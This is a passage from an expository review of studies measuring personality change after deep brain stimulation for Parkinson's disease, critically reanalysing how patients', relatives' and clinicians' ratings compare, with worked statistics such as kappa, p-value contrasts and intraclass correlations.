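| Barratt Impulsiveness Scale | Patient | 30 statements, rated by frequency | Changes the patient does not notice; the kind of impulsiveness, if only the total is reported |
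| Iowa Scales of Personality Change | Relative | 26 characteristics, rated 1–7 for "before" and "now" | Neutral or welcome changes; errors of memory |
| Frontal Systems Behavior Scale | Patient and relative | 46 items on apathy, disinhibition and planning | Changes unrelated to frontal brain damage |
| Semi-structured interview | Patient, relative or both | Open answers, which researchers sort into themes | How common a change is |
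| Visual scales for chosen characteristics | Patient and relative | A mark on a line for each of three characteristics | New problems that nobody feared beforehand |

### Ratings from memory

People make a prospective rating before the operation and repeat it afterwards. They make a retrospective rating only after the operation, describing from memory what the patient was like before or how the patient has changed. Retrospective studies are cheaper because researchers can recruit patients who had surgery years ago, but errors of memory affect the results. Researchers call these errors recall bias when they tend in one direction.

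Suppose a woman would have rated her husband's impatience 4 on the Iowa scale two weeks before his surgery. A year later he is just as impatient and she would rate him 4 again, so a prospective study would record no change. But the researcher first contacts her at the end of that year, when the couple have been quarrelling about money for months. The time before the operation now seems peaceful to her, and she remembers him as a 2. Her ratings of 2 for before the surgery and 4 for now meet the Iowa criterion for an acquired disturbance.

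Her husband is delighted that he can walk to the shops again, and he remembers everything before surgery as worse than it was. He rates himself 5 for then and 4 for now, an improvement of one point. He and his wife differ by three points on how much he has changed, although they agree completely about what he is like today and he has not actually changed.

*Personality change following head injury* compared head-injured patients with 28 people who had injured other parts of the body. Both groups completed a short NEO inventory twice in one sitting, once for their personality before the accident and once for the present. Both reported changes in neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness, and their ratings did not differ. The accident and its aftermath may have changed the people without head injuries, or they may have remembered their earlier lives as better than they were. Either way,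 a researcher who had studied only the head-injured patients would probably have attributed the changes to brain damage.

Memory can also create a link between two ratings. Brezovar and colleagues asked relatives how much the patient had changed and what the patient's traits had been before DBS. Relatives who remembered a less conscientious patient also tended to report more deterioration. They conclude that such patients may be more vulnerable to deterioration, but a relative who is angry with the patient now could answer both questions more negatively. The patients' own ratings showed no significant link.

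The meaning of "before" also depends on the instructions given with the form. Barrash's instructions refer to the years before the illness, but Brezovar and colleagues asked about the time before surgery, when their patients had already been ill for many years. Change scores from their study are therefore not comparable with those from studies that followed the original instructions.

Prospective ratings are better evidence of what happened after surgery than ratings from memory, but patients who are about to have a brain operation may be unusually anxious, or may play down their problems for fear that the surgeon will turn them away. Ratings made before surgery also don't show what the patient was like before the illness, so a careful study would collect a rating of that period from memory as well.

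Arten and Hamdan compared patients who had had deep brain stimulation (DBS) with patients on drugs alone and found lower extraversion in the DBS group. But the DBS patients had been ill for 17 years on average and the others for about nine, and nobody had measured either group earlier. The difference may have existed before the operation.

### How much change counts

Lewis and colleagues asked patients and relatives a yes-or-no question, which also left each person to decide how much change was enough to answer yes. With a 44-item inventory, the researchers have to make that decision instead.

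Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, reworked the Big Five Inventory so that patients and relatives marked each characteristic as increased, decreased or unchanged since treatment began, which for the typical DBS patient was four years earlier. They scored an increase as +1 and a decrease as −1, and recorded a change in a trait whenever its sum was not zero. Under this rule, a single item could decide the result. A patient who marked seven of the eight extraversion items as unchanged and one as decreased, for example, counted as less extraverted.

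Under this rule, even random answers produce many changes. Suppose nobody's extraversion has changed, but people are unsure about some items, so each item has a one-in-ten chance of being marked "increased" and the same chance of being marked "decreased". About two thirds of people would still have a nonzero sum, half of these in each direction. Random answers cannot explain why most of Scharfenort and colleagues' DBS patients changed in the same direction on extraversion. But because random answers can produce so many changes, we can infer little from the percentages about how large the changes were.

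Other teams required a larger change. Merner and colleagues counted a change on one of their visual scales as meaningful only if it was at least one standard deviation, and the Iowa rule requires two points on a seven-point scale. Averages also need careful interpretation. In Brezovar and colleagues' study, relatives' average rating for planning and judgement worsened by slightly more than half a point. That could mean a slight change in most of the 27 patients, or a change of three points in five of them and none in the other 22, and the difference matters when advising a couple before surgery.

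### Changes that the scales did not register

Lewis and colleagues combined their interviews with standard scales that, according to Ineichen and colleagues, covered quality of life, depression, anxiety, apathy, mania, impulsiveness, hypomanic personality and general mental ability. The scales largely failed to register the changes that people described in the interviews. One exception was the Hypomanic Personality Scale, which measures a lasting tendency to be unusually energetic, cheerful and self-confident. Scores on it differed between the groups that Lewis and colleagues compared but did not change over time, so the difference was probably there before the operation.

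Ineichen and colleagues take the mismatch as evidence that the field needs better instruments. That is plausible, since a depression questionnaire has no item about overestimating oneself. Patients also filled in most of the scales themselves, so the scales were unlikely to capture a change that only a relative had noticed. But the interviews could equally have been at fault, if people described changes that were small or that they had misremembered. To find out, researchers would have to give relatives the same scales, or check specific incidents from the interviews against another source.

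By 2016, more than 100,000 people had received DBS, yet Ineichen and colleagues found in their review that few instruments could validly measure changes in personality, and that relatives' ratings were almost never used in ordinary practice. They wanted prospective studies with control groups, and new tests of the skills behind social behaviour, such as noticing that an action might hurt somebody. A patient could lose this skill while still sincerely believing that hurting people is wrong, and a questionnaire about his values would not detect the loss. The team had built a computer-based test of this skill.

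Since then researchers have added several tools, though none does everything the review asked for. *A new tool to measure the impact of deep brain stimulation* (Maier, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) introduced the DBS Impairment Scale, which grew out of interviews with patients and relatives. Its 22 items cover walking, thinking, speech, apathy, impulsiveness and trouble with the device, and patients rate each from 0 to 4. *Longitudinal Analysis of the Deep Brain Stimulation Impairment Scale* (Broetzmann, Semmler and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to follow patients on the scale from before surgery to a year afterwards. Apathy and impulsiveness did not change significantly among the 33 patients, but the scale has only three items for each. Relatives do not answer the questions, so the scale will not detect impulsiveness that a patient does not notice in himself.

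In 2021, Wilt and colleagues were still calling for new assessments that several people could complete about the same patient. The University of Iowa's *ISPC Manual* (2026) lists translations of the older Iowa scales into French, German, Spanish, Italian and Slovenian, and an adaptation for healthy adults. Researchers could help fill an important gap by giving the adaptation to the spouses of healthy people in their sixties, to learn how much change spouses report over a few years when nobody has had a brain operation.

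## Studies in which relatives report changes that patients deny

Much of the evidence that relatives notice personality changes that patients deny comes from four small studies of people with Parkinson's disease, each with 17 to 27 relatives of DBS patients. In every study, the relatives' answers differed from the patients' in some respect. But not all of the studies compared the two sets of answers with each other, which is necessary to tell whether they differed by more than chance.

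### A significant change in one group only

Pham and colleagues predicted that patients might overlook changes in themselves that their relatives noticed, because earlier research had linked poor awareness of one's own deficits to faults in the circuits between the frontal lobes and deeper parts of the brain. They tested 40 patients at Oslo University Hospital before STN surgery and again after three months of stimulation. Ratings on the UPPS scale for lack of premeditation, where a higher score means that a person thinks less before acting, rose by an average of 3.1 points among the 17 relatives and 1.3 points among the 20 patients who completed the scale.

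To judge whether a rise like this could be a fluke, researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a change at least as large if nothing had really changed. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value was 0.027 for the relatives and 0.229 for the patients. Pham and colleagues concluded from this difference that the relatives seemed more sensitive to the change than the patients were.

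That conclusion does not follow, because each p-value comes from comparing one group's change with zero, not with the other group's change. Both groups' ratings moved in the same direction. Given how much the patients' scores varied, an average rise of about 2.2 points would have been significant. If their average rise had been 2.3 instead of 1.3, the paper would presumably have reported that both groups noticed the change, although the relatives' average would still have been higher.

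A p-value above 0.05 also does not show that nothing changed, as *Interaction effect*, a paper on this kind of analysis, explains. The range of average changes reasonably consistent with the patients' answers (the 95% confidence interval) runs from about −0.9 to 3.5 points, which includes both zero and the 3.1 points that the relatives reported.

The proper test compares the two rises with each other. They differ by 1.8 points, and the standard error of that difference, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 1.6 if we treat the two groups as independent. A difference at least this large would arise by chance roughly one time in four if patients and relatives perceived the same change on average. Pham and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between patients' and relatives' ratings on any of the four UPPS scales, but in their discussion they give more weight to the contrast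 between the two p-values.

The mistake is common. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* includes it, and *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles that found it in about half of those whose design made it possible. The mistake also spreads when other researchers cite the result. For example, De Haan and colleagues wrote that the Oslo patients rated themselves as unchanged in premeditation, and Brezovar and colleagues cited the study as showing that relatives are more sensitive to personality change than patients.

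The average scores also make the patients look less oblivious. Before surgery, the patients rated their own lack of premeditation at 22.2, while the relatives rated it at 20.8, so the patients considered themselves slightly hastier than their relatives did. Three months after surgery the averages were 23.5 and 24.5. The two sides were never much more than a point apart, and a patient who reported little change may simply have thought of himself as hasty all along. (The relatives' averages imply a rise of 3.7 points, not 3.1. The paper does not explain this, but even the larger figure would not make the difference between the groups significant.)

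Pham and colleagues also ran 17 comparisons of scores before and after surgery: seven for the Temperament and Character Inventory, eight for the two versions of the UPPS and two for the Eysenck questionnaire. If nothing had changed, we would still expect about one of the 17 to be significant by chance, and three were. The Bonferroni correction guards against false positives by dividing the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Here that gives about 0.003, and none of the three results meets it. Pham and colleagues acknowledged the risk of false positives but thought their findings fairly robust, partly because not all of the impulsiveness scores had changed. This is weak reassurance, since false positives also tend to appear as a few significant results among many that are not.

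Two of the three significant results came from the patients. They rated themselves lower on Persistence, the tendency to keep going despite frustration and tiredness (p = 0.006), and on Self-Transcendence, a measure of spirituality and a sense of connection beyond oneself (p = 0.024). Pham and colleagues interpret lower Persistence as a form of impulsiveness. The patients therefore reported a change in the direction the researchers expected, but on a questionnaire that the relatives did not complete.

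The Oslo team later published results from a year after surgery in *Impulsivity in Parkinson's disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation* (Pham, Skogseid and colleagues, 2021). Relatives' ratings for lack of premeditation were 1.9 points higher than before the operation (17 relatives, p = 0.09), and patients' ratings were 1.0 point higher (32 patients, p = 0.38). The team wondered whether the increase at three months had been temporary. It may have been, but a significant result at three months and a non-significant one at a year do not show that the increase faded, for the same reason that the original contrast between relatives' and patients' ratings did not show a conflict.

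Persistence, however, fell again, from 2.4 to 1.8 among the 47 patients who completed that questionnaire both times. Many of them had probably taken part in the first study too, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, this drop, which patients reported in themselves, is the most consistent finding from Oslo.

### Counting the pairs who disagree

Lewis and colleagues asked patients and relatives whether the patient's personality had changed. Six of 27 patients (22%) and 10 of 23 relatives (43%) said that it had, so relatives reported changes about twice as often. In three pairs, the patient and the relative both reported a change. One of these was the couple in which the patient said that he enjoyed life more and his partner said that he overestimated himself.

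Suppose that all six patients who reported a change had a relative who also gave an interview. The 23 pairs then divide as follows:

| | Relative reports a change | Relative reports no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient reports a change | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Patient reports no change | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 23 |

Patient and relative gave the same answer in 13 of the 23 pairs, or 57%. That may sound respectable, but people often agree by accident, particularly when most of them answer no. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement beyond chance that allows for this:

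kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the proportion of pairs that would agree by chance if patients' and relatives' answers were unrelated. Six of the 23 patients and 10 of the 23 relatives said yes, so both would say yes in 6/23 × 10/23 of the pairs, or 0.113. Both would say no in 17/23 × 13/23, or 0.418. The expected agreement is the sum of these, 0.531. The observed agreement was 0.565, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.531) ÷ (1 − 0.531), or about 0.07.

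A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The kappa here was 0.07, so knowing a patient's answer would have given a clinician almost no help in predicting the relative's. With only 23 pairs, the estimate is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with values from roughly −0.4 to 0.5. Kappa could not have reached 1 in this study because more relatives than patients reported a change. Even if the relative of every patient who reported a change had agreed, kappa would have been only about 0.63.

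In seven of the ten pairs who gave different answers, only the relative reported a change; in the other three, only the patient did. If the two kinds of mismatch were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34% of the time (exact p = 0.34). Although agreement was low, the study therefore gives little reason to think that relatives generally notice more changes than patients do.

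These results depend on the assumption about the six patients, because four of the 27 had no relative interviewed. If two of the three patients whose reports seem to lack support were among those four, the split would be 7 to 1, with a p-value of 0.07. If all three were, it would be 7 to 0, with a p-value of about 0.016, and kappa would rise to 0.33. Patients and relatives would then have agreed more often, but the evidence that relatives report more change would be stronger. It is unlikely that all three were among the four, unless people who feel that they have changed are less likely to have a relative willing to be interviewed.

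### How much patients and relatives disagree without surgery

A recent Scandinavian study of people taking dopamine agonists suggests that patients and relatives often disagree, which makes ten mismatches in 23 pairs less striking. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026), 42 patients and their relatives independently completed the QUIP-RS, a questionnaire about impulse control disorders. Twenty patients gave themselves a higher total than their relative did, 17 gave themselves a lower one, and only five pairs agreed exactly.

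The average difference between patients' and relatives' scores was 0.3 points on a scale that runs to 112. But Staubo and colleagues also calculated limits of agreement, the range in which about 95% of the differences should fall, and these ran from 19 points in one direction to almost 20 in the other. That is a very wide range for a group in which half the patients scored 5 or less. Whom one asked therefore made little difference on average, but it could matter a great deal for a particular patient.

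When patients and relatives disagreed, it was usually the patient who reported the problem, which was also unexpected. Five patients scored above the cut-off for an impulse control disorder, but their relatives' answers confirmed only two of these cases. The other three all concerned sexual behaviour. In one other pair, only the relative's answers were above the cut-off, for compulsive shopping and binge eating. On a second questionnaire about the same kinds of behaviour, patients again tended to report more problems than their relatives did, with an average total of 6.5 against 4.8. Staubo and colleagues speculate that people with the most severe problems may hide them at home, out of shame or fear of losing their medication.

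An earlier Swiss study by Baumann-Vogel and colleagues, which used this second questionnaire with 64 pairs, found the reverse. Relatives reported more aimless repetitive activity, excessive sexual behaviour and misuse of dopamine drugs than the patients did. The Swiss patients had been ill for almost 12 years on average, compared with less than eight in the later study, and had higher scores. Either factor might explain the conflicting results, as might growing awareness of these disorders since the Swiss study.

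Staubo and colleagues measured current problems rather than changes, and they had complete answers from relatives for only 42 of their 100 participants, so we cannot use their results to estimate how often patients and relatives will disagree about personality change. But the results show that a patient and a relative can give very different accounts in a study unrelated to an operation, and that the relative's account is not always the more worrying one. A DBS study would need to find more disagreement than this, or disagreement that leans more clearly in one direction, before the operation becomes the obvious explanation.

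### Comparing the two ratings directly

Brezovar and colleagues did test patients' ratings against relatives'. They asked 27 patients in Ljubljana and their relatives to complete the Iowa scales for two periods, before surgery and now. The relatives reported deterioration in planning and judgement and in social behaviour, while the patients reported almost none. These were the average ratings, on which 3 is ordinary functioning and 5 is a problem:

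| Group of characteristics | Who rated the patient | Before surgery | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and judgement | Relatives | 3.05 | 3.61 |
| Planning and judgement | Patients | 3.06 | 2.99 |
| Social behaviour | Relatives | 2.52 | 2.99 |
| Social behaviour | Patients | 2.50 | 2.53 |

Brezovar and colleagues found that relatives reported more deterioration than patients in planning and judgement (p = 0.038) and in social behaviour (p = 0.031), but found no significant difference for irritability, motivation or distress. With five comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.01, and neither result meets it. But the correction is strict, especially when the measures overlap, as these do, and two results below 0.05 are more than we would expect from five tests if patients and relatives saw the same changes. This is suggestive evidence of a conflict, and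 better evidence than the Oslo study provides.

The table also shows that patients and relatives described the time before surgery almost identically but differed about the present. If the relatives were only remembering the past as better than it was, we would expect them to have rated it more favourably than the patients did, but they did not. Everyone gave both ratings on the same occasion, however, so patients and relatives could still have shared a distorted memory of the time before surgery.

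The relatives do not seem to have been negative about everything, either. They reported that poor judgement, lack of stamina and irritability had each worsened in more than 30% of patients. They reported worsening in fewer than 10% for vanity and manipulativeness, two of the control scales that should reveal exaggeration. The patients agreed with the relatives about one of these problems, since 30% or more also said that their stamina had declined.

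The deterioration that relatives saw in planning and judgement may not be statistically significant. Brezovar and colleagues give it a p-value of 0.010 and write that it remains significant after correction. But their test statistic, −2.321, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.020 on the usual two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction. At 0.020, the result would not be significant after correction. The non-significant results in the same table appear to be two-sided, so the team probably did not choose a one-sided test for the whole analysis.

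The dates are also inconsistent. The reported average time between surgery and the questionnaires is 11 months, but 16 of the 27 patients had surgery in Munich between 2008 and 2014, and everyone completed the questionnaires in 2017. Those 16 had therefore had the stimulator for at least two years, and some perhaps for as long as nine. Even if the other 11 had answered on the day of their surgery, the average would have been over 14 months. People were apparently recalling a time further back than reported, which makes the retrospective ratings less reliable.

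The sample may also have lacked the most relevant patients. Of 42 candidates, seven declined to take part and Brezovar and colleagues excluded eight because of complications. Most of the complications were infections and bleeding, but one patient had become depressed after the operation and two were severely agitated. The relatives of these three would presumably have had much to report. Excluding them makes sense in a study of lasting traits, but the results therefore cannot show how often families see serious changes of behaviour after DBS, or how often patients deny them.

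In Scharfenort and colleagues' study, by contrast, the patients themselves reported several unwelcome changes. Among the 17 pairs in which the patient had DBS, 12 patients and 13 relatives said that the patient had become less extraverted. Eleven patients and 14 relatives reported an increase in neuroticism.

The patients disagreed with their relatives about agreeableness, which includes trust, helpfulness and consideration for others. Eight patients thought they had become more agreeable, while some relatives thought the patients had become less agreeable, and the difference was significant (p = 0.008). Scharfenort and colleagues put the number of these relatives at four in their abstract and seven in their results. Seven is probably correct, because the results also give the figure as 41.2%, which is seven out of 17.

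Of the results in the four studies, this comes closest to a flat contradiction, with one side reporting an improvement and the other a deterioration. But the published counts don't show that any patient and relative contradicted each other in this way. Eight patients reported becoming more agreeable and seven relatives reported a decline, and in a group of 17 pairs these reports could all have come from different pairs. Scharfenort and colleagues used a test that compares each patient with their own relative, so relatives probably did tend to give lower ratings than the patients they were paired with. The test can't show how many relatives reported a decline. A table like the one for Lewis and colleagues' study would have shown whether any pair disagreed about the direction of change.

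The result was also one of ten comparisons, because Scharfenort and colleagues compared patients with relatives on five traits in both the DBS group and a group of 15 patients who received levodopa through a pump into the intestine. If the ten tests were independent, the probability that at least one would produce a p-value of 0.008 or less by chance is about 8%. They note that the difference was significant only among the DBS pairs, but this does not show that DBS patients and their relatives disagree more than pump patients and theirs. As in the Oslo study, showing that would have required comparing the two treatment groups.

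Ten of the 15 pump patients and 11 of their relatives reported a decline in conscientiousness, and 11 relatives also reported more neuroticism. Pump treatment involves no electrodes, so the disease or aging may account for much of what the DBS patients and their relatives agreed on. The comparison is rough, because patients were not randomly assigned to treatments and the typical pump patient had been treated for only six months, compared with four years for DBS.

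The people who answered may not have been typical either. Most of the pairs came from a postal survey of 67 patients. Of these, 39 returned the questionnaire, and the researchers discarded 12 of the responses because too many answers were missing. Seven of the 17 DBS patients said that their movement symptoms had worsened since treatment began, while eight said that they had improved. This is a disappointing result for an operation meant mainly to improve movement, even allowing for several years of advancing disease. Disappointment may have led both patients and relatives to remember the time before surgery too fondly.

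*Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation* found a clearer gap. Patients and families gave similar ratings before the operation, but afterwards the families rated the patients as more apathetic and disinhibited than the patients rated themselves. The clinicians' ratings had worsened too. However, Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms*, followed 64 pairs from before surgery and concluded that stimulation did not alter how relatives judged the patients' psychiatric symptoms. In Mellace and colleagues' study, relatives largely shared the patients' view that they had improved.

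Larger studies could reduce the uncertainty considerably. Pham and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 34 patients to detect a moderate change from before surgery to after. Testing whether relatives see more change than patients do is harder, because both sets of ratings contain errors. If the real difference is the 1.8 points found in Oslo, and scores vary as much as they did there, researchers would need about 60 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming that patients' and relatives' ratings of change were moderately correlated. They would need nearly 120 if the ratings were unrelated. None of the four studies had more than 27 pairs in which the patient had DBS.

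## What clinicians report, and studies in which all sides agree

The four small studies compared patients with relatives and left clinicians out. A clinician's rating could help settle a disagreement between a patient and a relative, as long as the clinician is not just repeating the relative's account. Levy, Zurawel and colleagues (2023) appear to provide such ratings in *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation motor and non-motor*. They report that clinicians' scores for personality and speech worsened after surgery, as relatives' scores did, while patients' own scores hardly changed.

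### Ratings from Tel Aviv

The team reviewed the records of 48 people with Parkinson's disease who had STN surgery at a Tel Aviv hospital in 2015 and 2016. They mainly wanted to know whether electrical recordings made during the operation could predict how well patients would do, so they discussed the disagreement between patients and relatives only briefly. Patients were assessed about three months before surgery and again about 16 months after it. Because the ratings were made at those times and only analysed later, relatives' overly favourable memories of the time before surgery cannot explain the results.

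Patients and relatives completed the Frontal Lobe Personality Scale, an earlier version of the Frontal Systems Behavior Scale. The relatives' total score worsened by an average of 11.7 points and the patients' by 3.7. For apathy, disinhibition and executive functioning (which includes planning and organising), the relatives' ratings each worsened by almost 5 points and the patients' by 1.3.

That gap is larger than the one in Oslo and comes from more patients, but the statistics are confusing. In one passage, Levy and colleagues give p-values between 0.052 and 0.068 for the relatives' ratings and call the decline non-significant. In another, they give p-values below 0.05 for what appear to be the same changes. They also say that patients' and relatives' scores differed significantly, but the p-values given seem to test each group's change separately, as Pham and colleagues' did. Without knowing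 how much the changes varied from pair to pair, a reader cannot test whether the patients' changes differed from the relatives'.

The clinicians' ratings are weaker support than they appear, because they don't show that clinicians noticed a personality change that patients had missed. The article gives no separate personality score from clinicians. The p-values it quotes for the decline that relatives and clinicians saw, 0.01 and 0.003, match those for a six-point scale of how easily people could understand the patient's speech. On that scale, the average rating fell by 0.33 points among clinicians, 0.83 among relatives and 0.56 among the patients themselves, so the patients reported a bigger decline in their speech than the clinicians did. The clinicians' smaller change was significant and the patients' was not, presumably because the clinicians' ratings varied less.

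The cognitive tests are more helpful. After surgery, patients did worse at listing words that begin with a given letter and at a card-sorting task that requires working out a rule and noticing when it changes. Both tests depend on the front of the brain, and the results fit the relatives' reports of poorer executive functioning better than the patients' reports of hardly any change. They provide much less evidence about apathy or disinhibition. About 19 months passed between the two assessments, so the disease could also have caused some of the decline, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge.

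All the patients and relatives nevertheless told the team that the declines in thinking and speech were tolerable given the patients' overall improvement, though they may have disagreed about how much had gone wrong.

### What DBS researchers have seen

Clinicians who have treated many patients can give a general impression of how often personality changes. To collect such impressions, Zuk, Sanchez and colleagues interviewed 23 researchers for *Researchers’ perspectives on changes in personality, mood, and behavior*. The researchers were working on newer DBS systems, including adaptive ones, which adjust the stimulation in response to signals from the brain. One called personality changes "rare". Another said that they could be fairly common in Parkinson's disease, depending on the target. A third said that in OCD they occur in "at least half the cases".

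Most of the researchers knew of changes in personality, mood or behaviour, but they were more divided about personality itself. *Changes in Personality, Mood, and Behavior Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Meier, 2023) reports that 57% said DBS could be associated with personality change and 22% denied it, which works out at 13 people and five. Meier suspects that they had seen much the same things but were using different definitions. The interviews give this some support, as one researcher doubted that "personality" was a scientific term at all and preferred to talk about mood, impulsivity and "neurobehavior".

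Psychiatrists use DBS to change how patients with OCD feel and behave, which makes the high estimate for OCD less surprising. Hoy, Little and Chiong (2023), in *Using Neuroscientific and Clinical Context to Assess and Manage Changes*, point out that the same effect can count as a success in one disease and a complication in another. Clinicians treating Parkinson's try to keep the current away from the part of the STN connected to emotion and motivation, while some surgeons treating OCD aim for that part, partly because they had seen stimulation lift the mood of people with Parkinson's. An estimate that covers both groups would therefore mix intended changes with unwanted ones. Hoy and colleagues also complain that many of the quotations are hard to interpret without knowing which disease and brain region the speaker had in mind.

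These estimates also depend partly on what families say. The interviewers asked researchers about effects they had noticed themselves or heard about from patients and relatives. A researcher who answered yes might have examined a patient during a manic episode or remembered a wife's complaint. One researcher said that, as far as they knew, their team tested memory and thinking but not personality. The interviews therefore show what kinds of change specialists have encountered, but not how common any of them is.

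Some clinicians would not count many of the changes that families describe as personality changes. In *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, Kubu and colleagues argue that apparent personality changes after DBS are often side effects of the treatment. If a patient becomes tearful when the clinician raises the voltage and recovers when she lowers it, his character has not changed in any lasting way. If the tearfulness develops slowly over a year and stays the same with the stimulator off, the disease is a more likely cause. This is a sensible way to look for the cause, and only the clinical team can do it properly. But a clinician who reasons this way can truthfully say that she has never seen DBS change anyone's personality, even if she has corrected dozens of episodes that frightened families. She also can't correct a side effect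 that nobody reports. A man who feels wonderful may not mention it, and if his wife stays at home during his appointments, it could last for years.

One researcher asked Zuk and colleagues whether a patient who felt destructively happy would be able to admit it, and whether it was fair for clinicians to tell him that this was no way to live. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised unwanted effects on personality and identity as a concern. Such effects are especially hard to manage when the patient does not accept that his mental state is harming him.

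Kubu and colleagues also describe a pilot study in which they asked 34 patients, at routine assessments before and after surgery, about personality change. Many patients said that Parkinson's disease had changed their personality, mostly for the worse. Fewer said that DBS had, and the changes they attributed to it were more often positive. Some patients may have been reluctant to complain because the hospital that provided the operation was asking the questions. Still, patients do report unwelcome changes in themselves, at least when they can attribute them to the disease.

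### Three ratings of the same improvement

Mellace and colleagues collected ratings from clinicians as well as from patients and relatives. Six months after STN surgery in Milan, 25 patients marked two lines from 0 (no improvement) to 10 (major improvement), one for their physical condition and one for their psychological condition. Relatives did the same for 21 of the patients, and three neurologists for 20. Neither the relatives nor the neurologists saw the patients' answers.

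Patients rated psychological improvement at 6.4 on average, relatives at 6.1 and neurologists at 5.9. Raters can disagree about individual patients even when their averages are this close. Suppose one patient rates her improvement 9, her husband rates it 3 and the neurologist rates it 6. A second patient rates his improvement 3, his wife rates it 9 and the neurologist rates it 6. All three groups average 6, but no two raters agreed about either patient.

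To check for this, Mellace and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between patients:

intraclass correlation = variation between patients ÷ (variation between patients + variation from disagreement and error)

If all three raters give one patient about 9 and another about 3, nearly all the variation is between patients and the result is close to 1. In the example where everybody averages 6, the result would be zero or lower. The figure was 0.74 for psychological improvement (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.90) and 0.69 for physical improvement. Mellace and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate to good and conclude that patients without major psychiatric or cognitive problems can report reliably on their own condition.

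That conclusion depends on which version of the intraclass correlation coefficient they used. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, distinguish the reliability of a single rater from the reliability of an average of several raters. The average is usually more reliable because averaging cancels out some of each rater's errors. The average version is right if the clinic will always average three ratings, but a neurologist who has only the patient's report needs the single-rater version.

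Mellace and colleagues do not say which version of the intraclass correlation they report, but their intervals and p-values fit the average of three raters. If the three-rater value is 0.74, the value for one rater is 0.74 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.74), or about 0.49, with an interval from roughly 0.19 to 0.75. Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor and values from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, and recommend judging reliability by the whole interval. By that standard, one person's rating had poor to moderate reliability.

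The sample was also very small for this purpose. Koo and Li advise using at least 30 varied subjects. Mellace and colleagues say that 20 patients had all three ratings, but the correlation they report between relatives' and neurologists' ratings is based on 16 pairs, and their confidence intervals fit 16 patients better than 20.

That correlation was 0.71, so the relatives and neurologists ranked the patients' psychological improvement fairly similarly. The patients' own ratings were less closely related to either group's, with correlations probably around 0.4 if the average across the three pairs of raters was about 0.49. There is therefore a hint of the familiar pattern, in which patients' views differ from those of relatives and clinicians, even in a study that seems to show all sides agreeing.

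The neurologists and relatives may have agreed because neurologists learn about a patient's life at home partly from relatives, so their agreement does not show that the patients were wrong. Mellace and colleagues suggest that the two groups may simply have been equally accurate or inaccurate, and note that outsiders judge visible symptoms better than anxiety or low mood.

Rating improvement is also different from rating personality. A man who is less depressed but has begun to interrupt everyone might get an 8 from himself, his wife and his neurologist because all three are thinking of the depression. The scale started at "no improvement", so a patient who had become worse would have scored 0, the same as one who had not changed. Mellace and colleagues add that some patients may have given a low rating because they had no psychological problem before surgery. The study therefore offers some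 evidence that people agree about how much DBS has helped, but very little about whether they agree on unwelcome changes in character.

### The characteristics that patients feared losing

Merner and colleagues asked about character more directly, and compared ratings made before and after surgery. They approached 58 consecutive patients approved for DBS at the Cleveland Clinic. Four had no relative who could take part, and two others dropped out before starting. Of the remaining 52, 49 completed all three assessments with their relatives. This is a better sample than most of the other studies had, because the researchers did not choose patients because they had complaints, and lost few of them during the study.

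Patients and relatives separately rated, from 0 to 10, the three characteristics that each patient most feared losing. Both groups' average ratings rose after surgery. The evidence for the patients' increase is strong. For the relatives, Merner and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but their test statistic of 6.746 would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.03 when comparing three occasions. The relatives' increase is therefore less certain than the article suggests.

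The changes that patients and relatives reported also tended to go together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.66 depending on the measure. The change in a patient's own rating was therefore a weak guide to the change in the relative's on some measures and a useful one on others. The increases were not related to how much the patient's movement had improved, which counts against the idea that people rated everything else higher because they were pleased with the steadier hands.

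Merner and colleagues counted each individual's changes of at least one standard deviation between the first assessment and the one at six months. Patients reported 38 such gains and five losses, with the losses occurring in four people. Relatives reported 37 gains and five losses, with the losses also occurring in four people.

The matching totals do not mean that patients and relatives identified the same losses. Merner and colleagues sorted the characteristics into broad groups, and the losses fell as follows:

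| Group of characteristics | Losses reported by patients | Losses reported by relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Self-regulation, such as being hard-working | 1 | 1 |
| Physical abilities | 1 | 0 |
| Virtues such as integrity and humility | 1 | 0 |
| Kindness and generosity | 0 | 1 |
| Positive emotions, such as humour and optimism | 0 | 1 |

Patients and relatives reported at most three of the same losses. At least two that patients reported were not marked losses in the relatives' ratings, and the reverse is true of at least two that relatives reported. For example, one relative thought the patient had become clearly less kind or generous, but no patient reported such a clear decline. We cannot tell whether that patient saw a smaller decline, no change or an improvement.

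### How many losses would error produce?

People do not mark a line in exactly the same place twice, even when nothing has changed, so some of the ten losses could be measurement error. The correlation of 0.828 between patients' average ratings at six and twelve months measures how reliable those ratings are. *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices* (Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formulas for calculating expected error from reliability.

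The typical error in one rating, called the standard error of measurement, is:

standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = standard deviation × √0.172, or about 0.41 standard deviations

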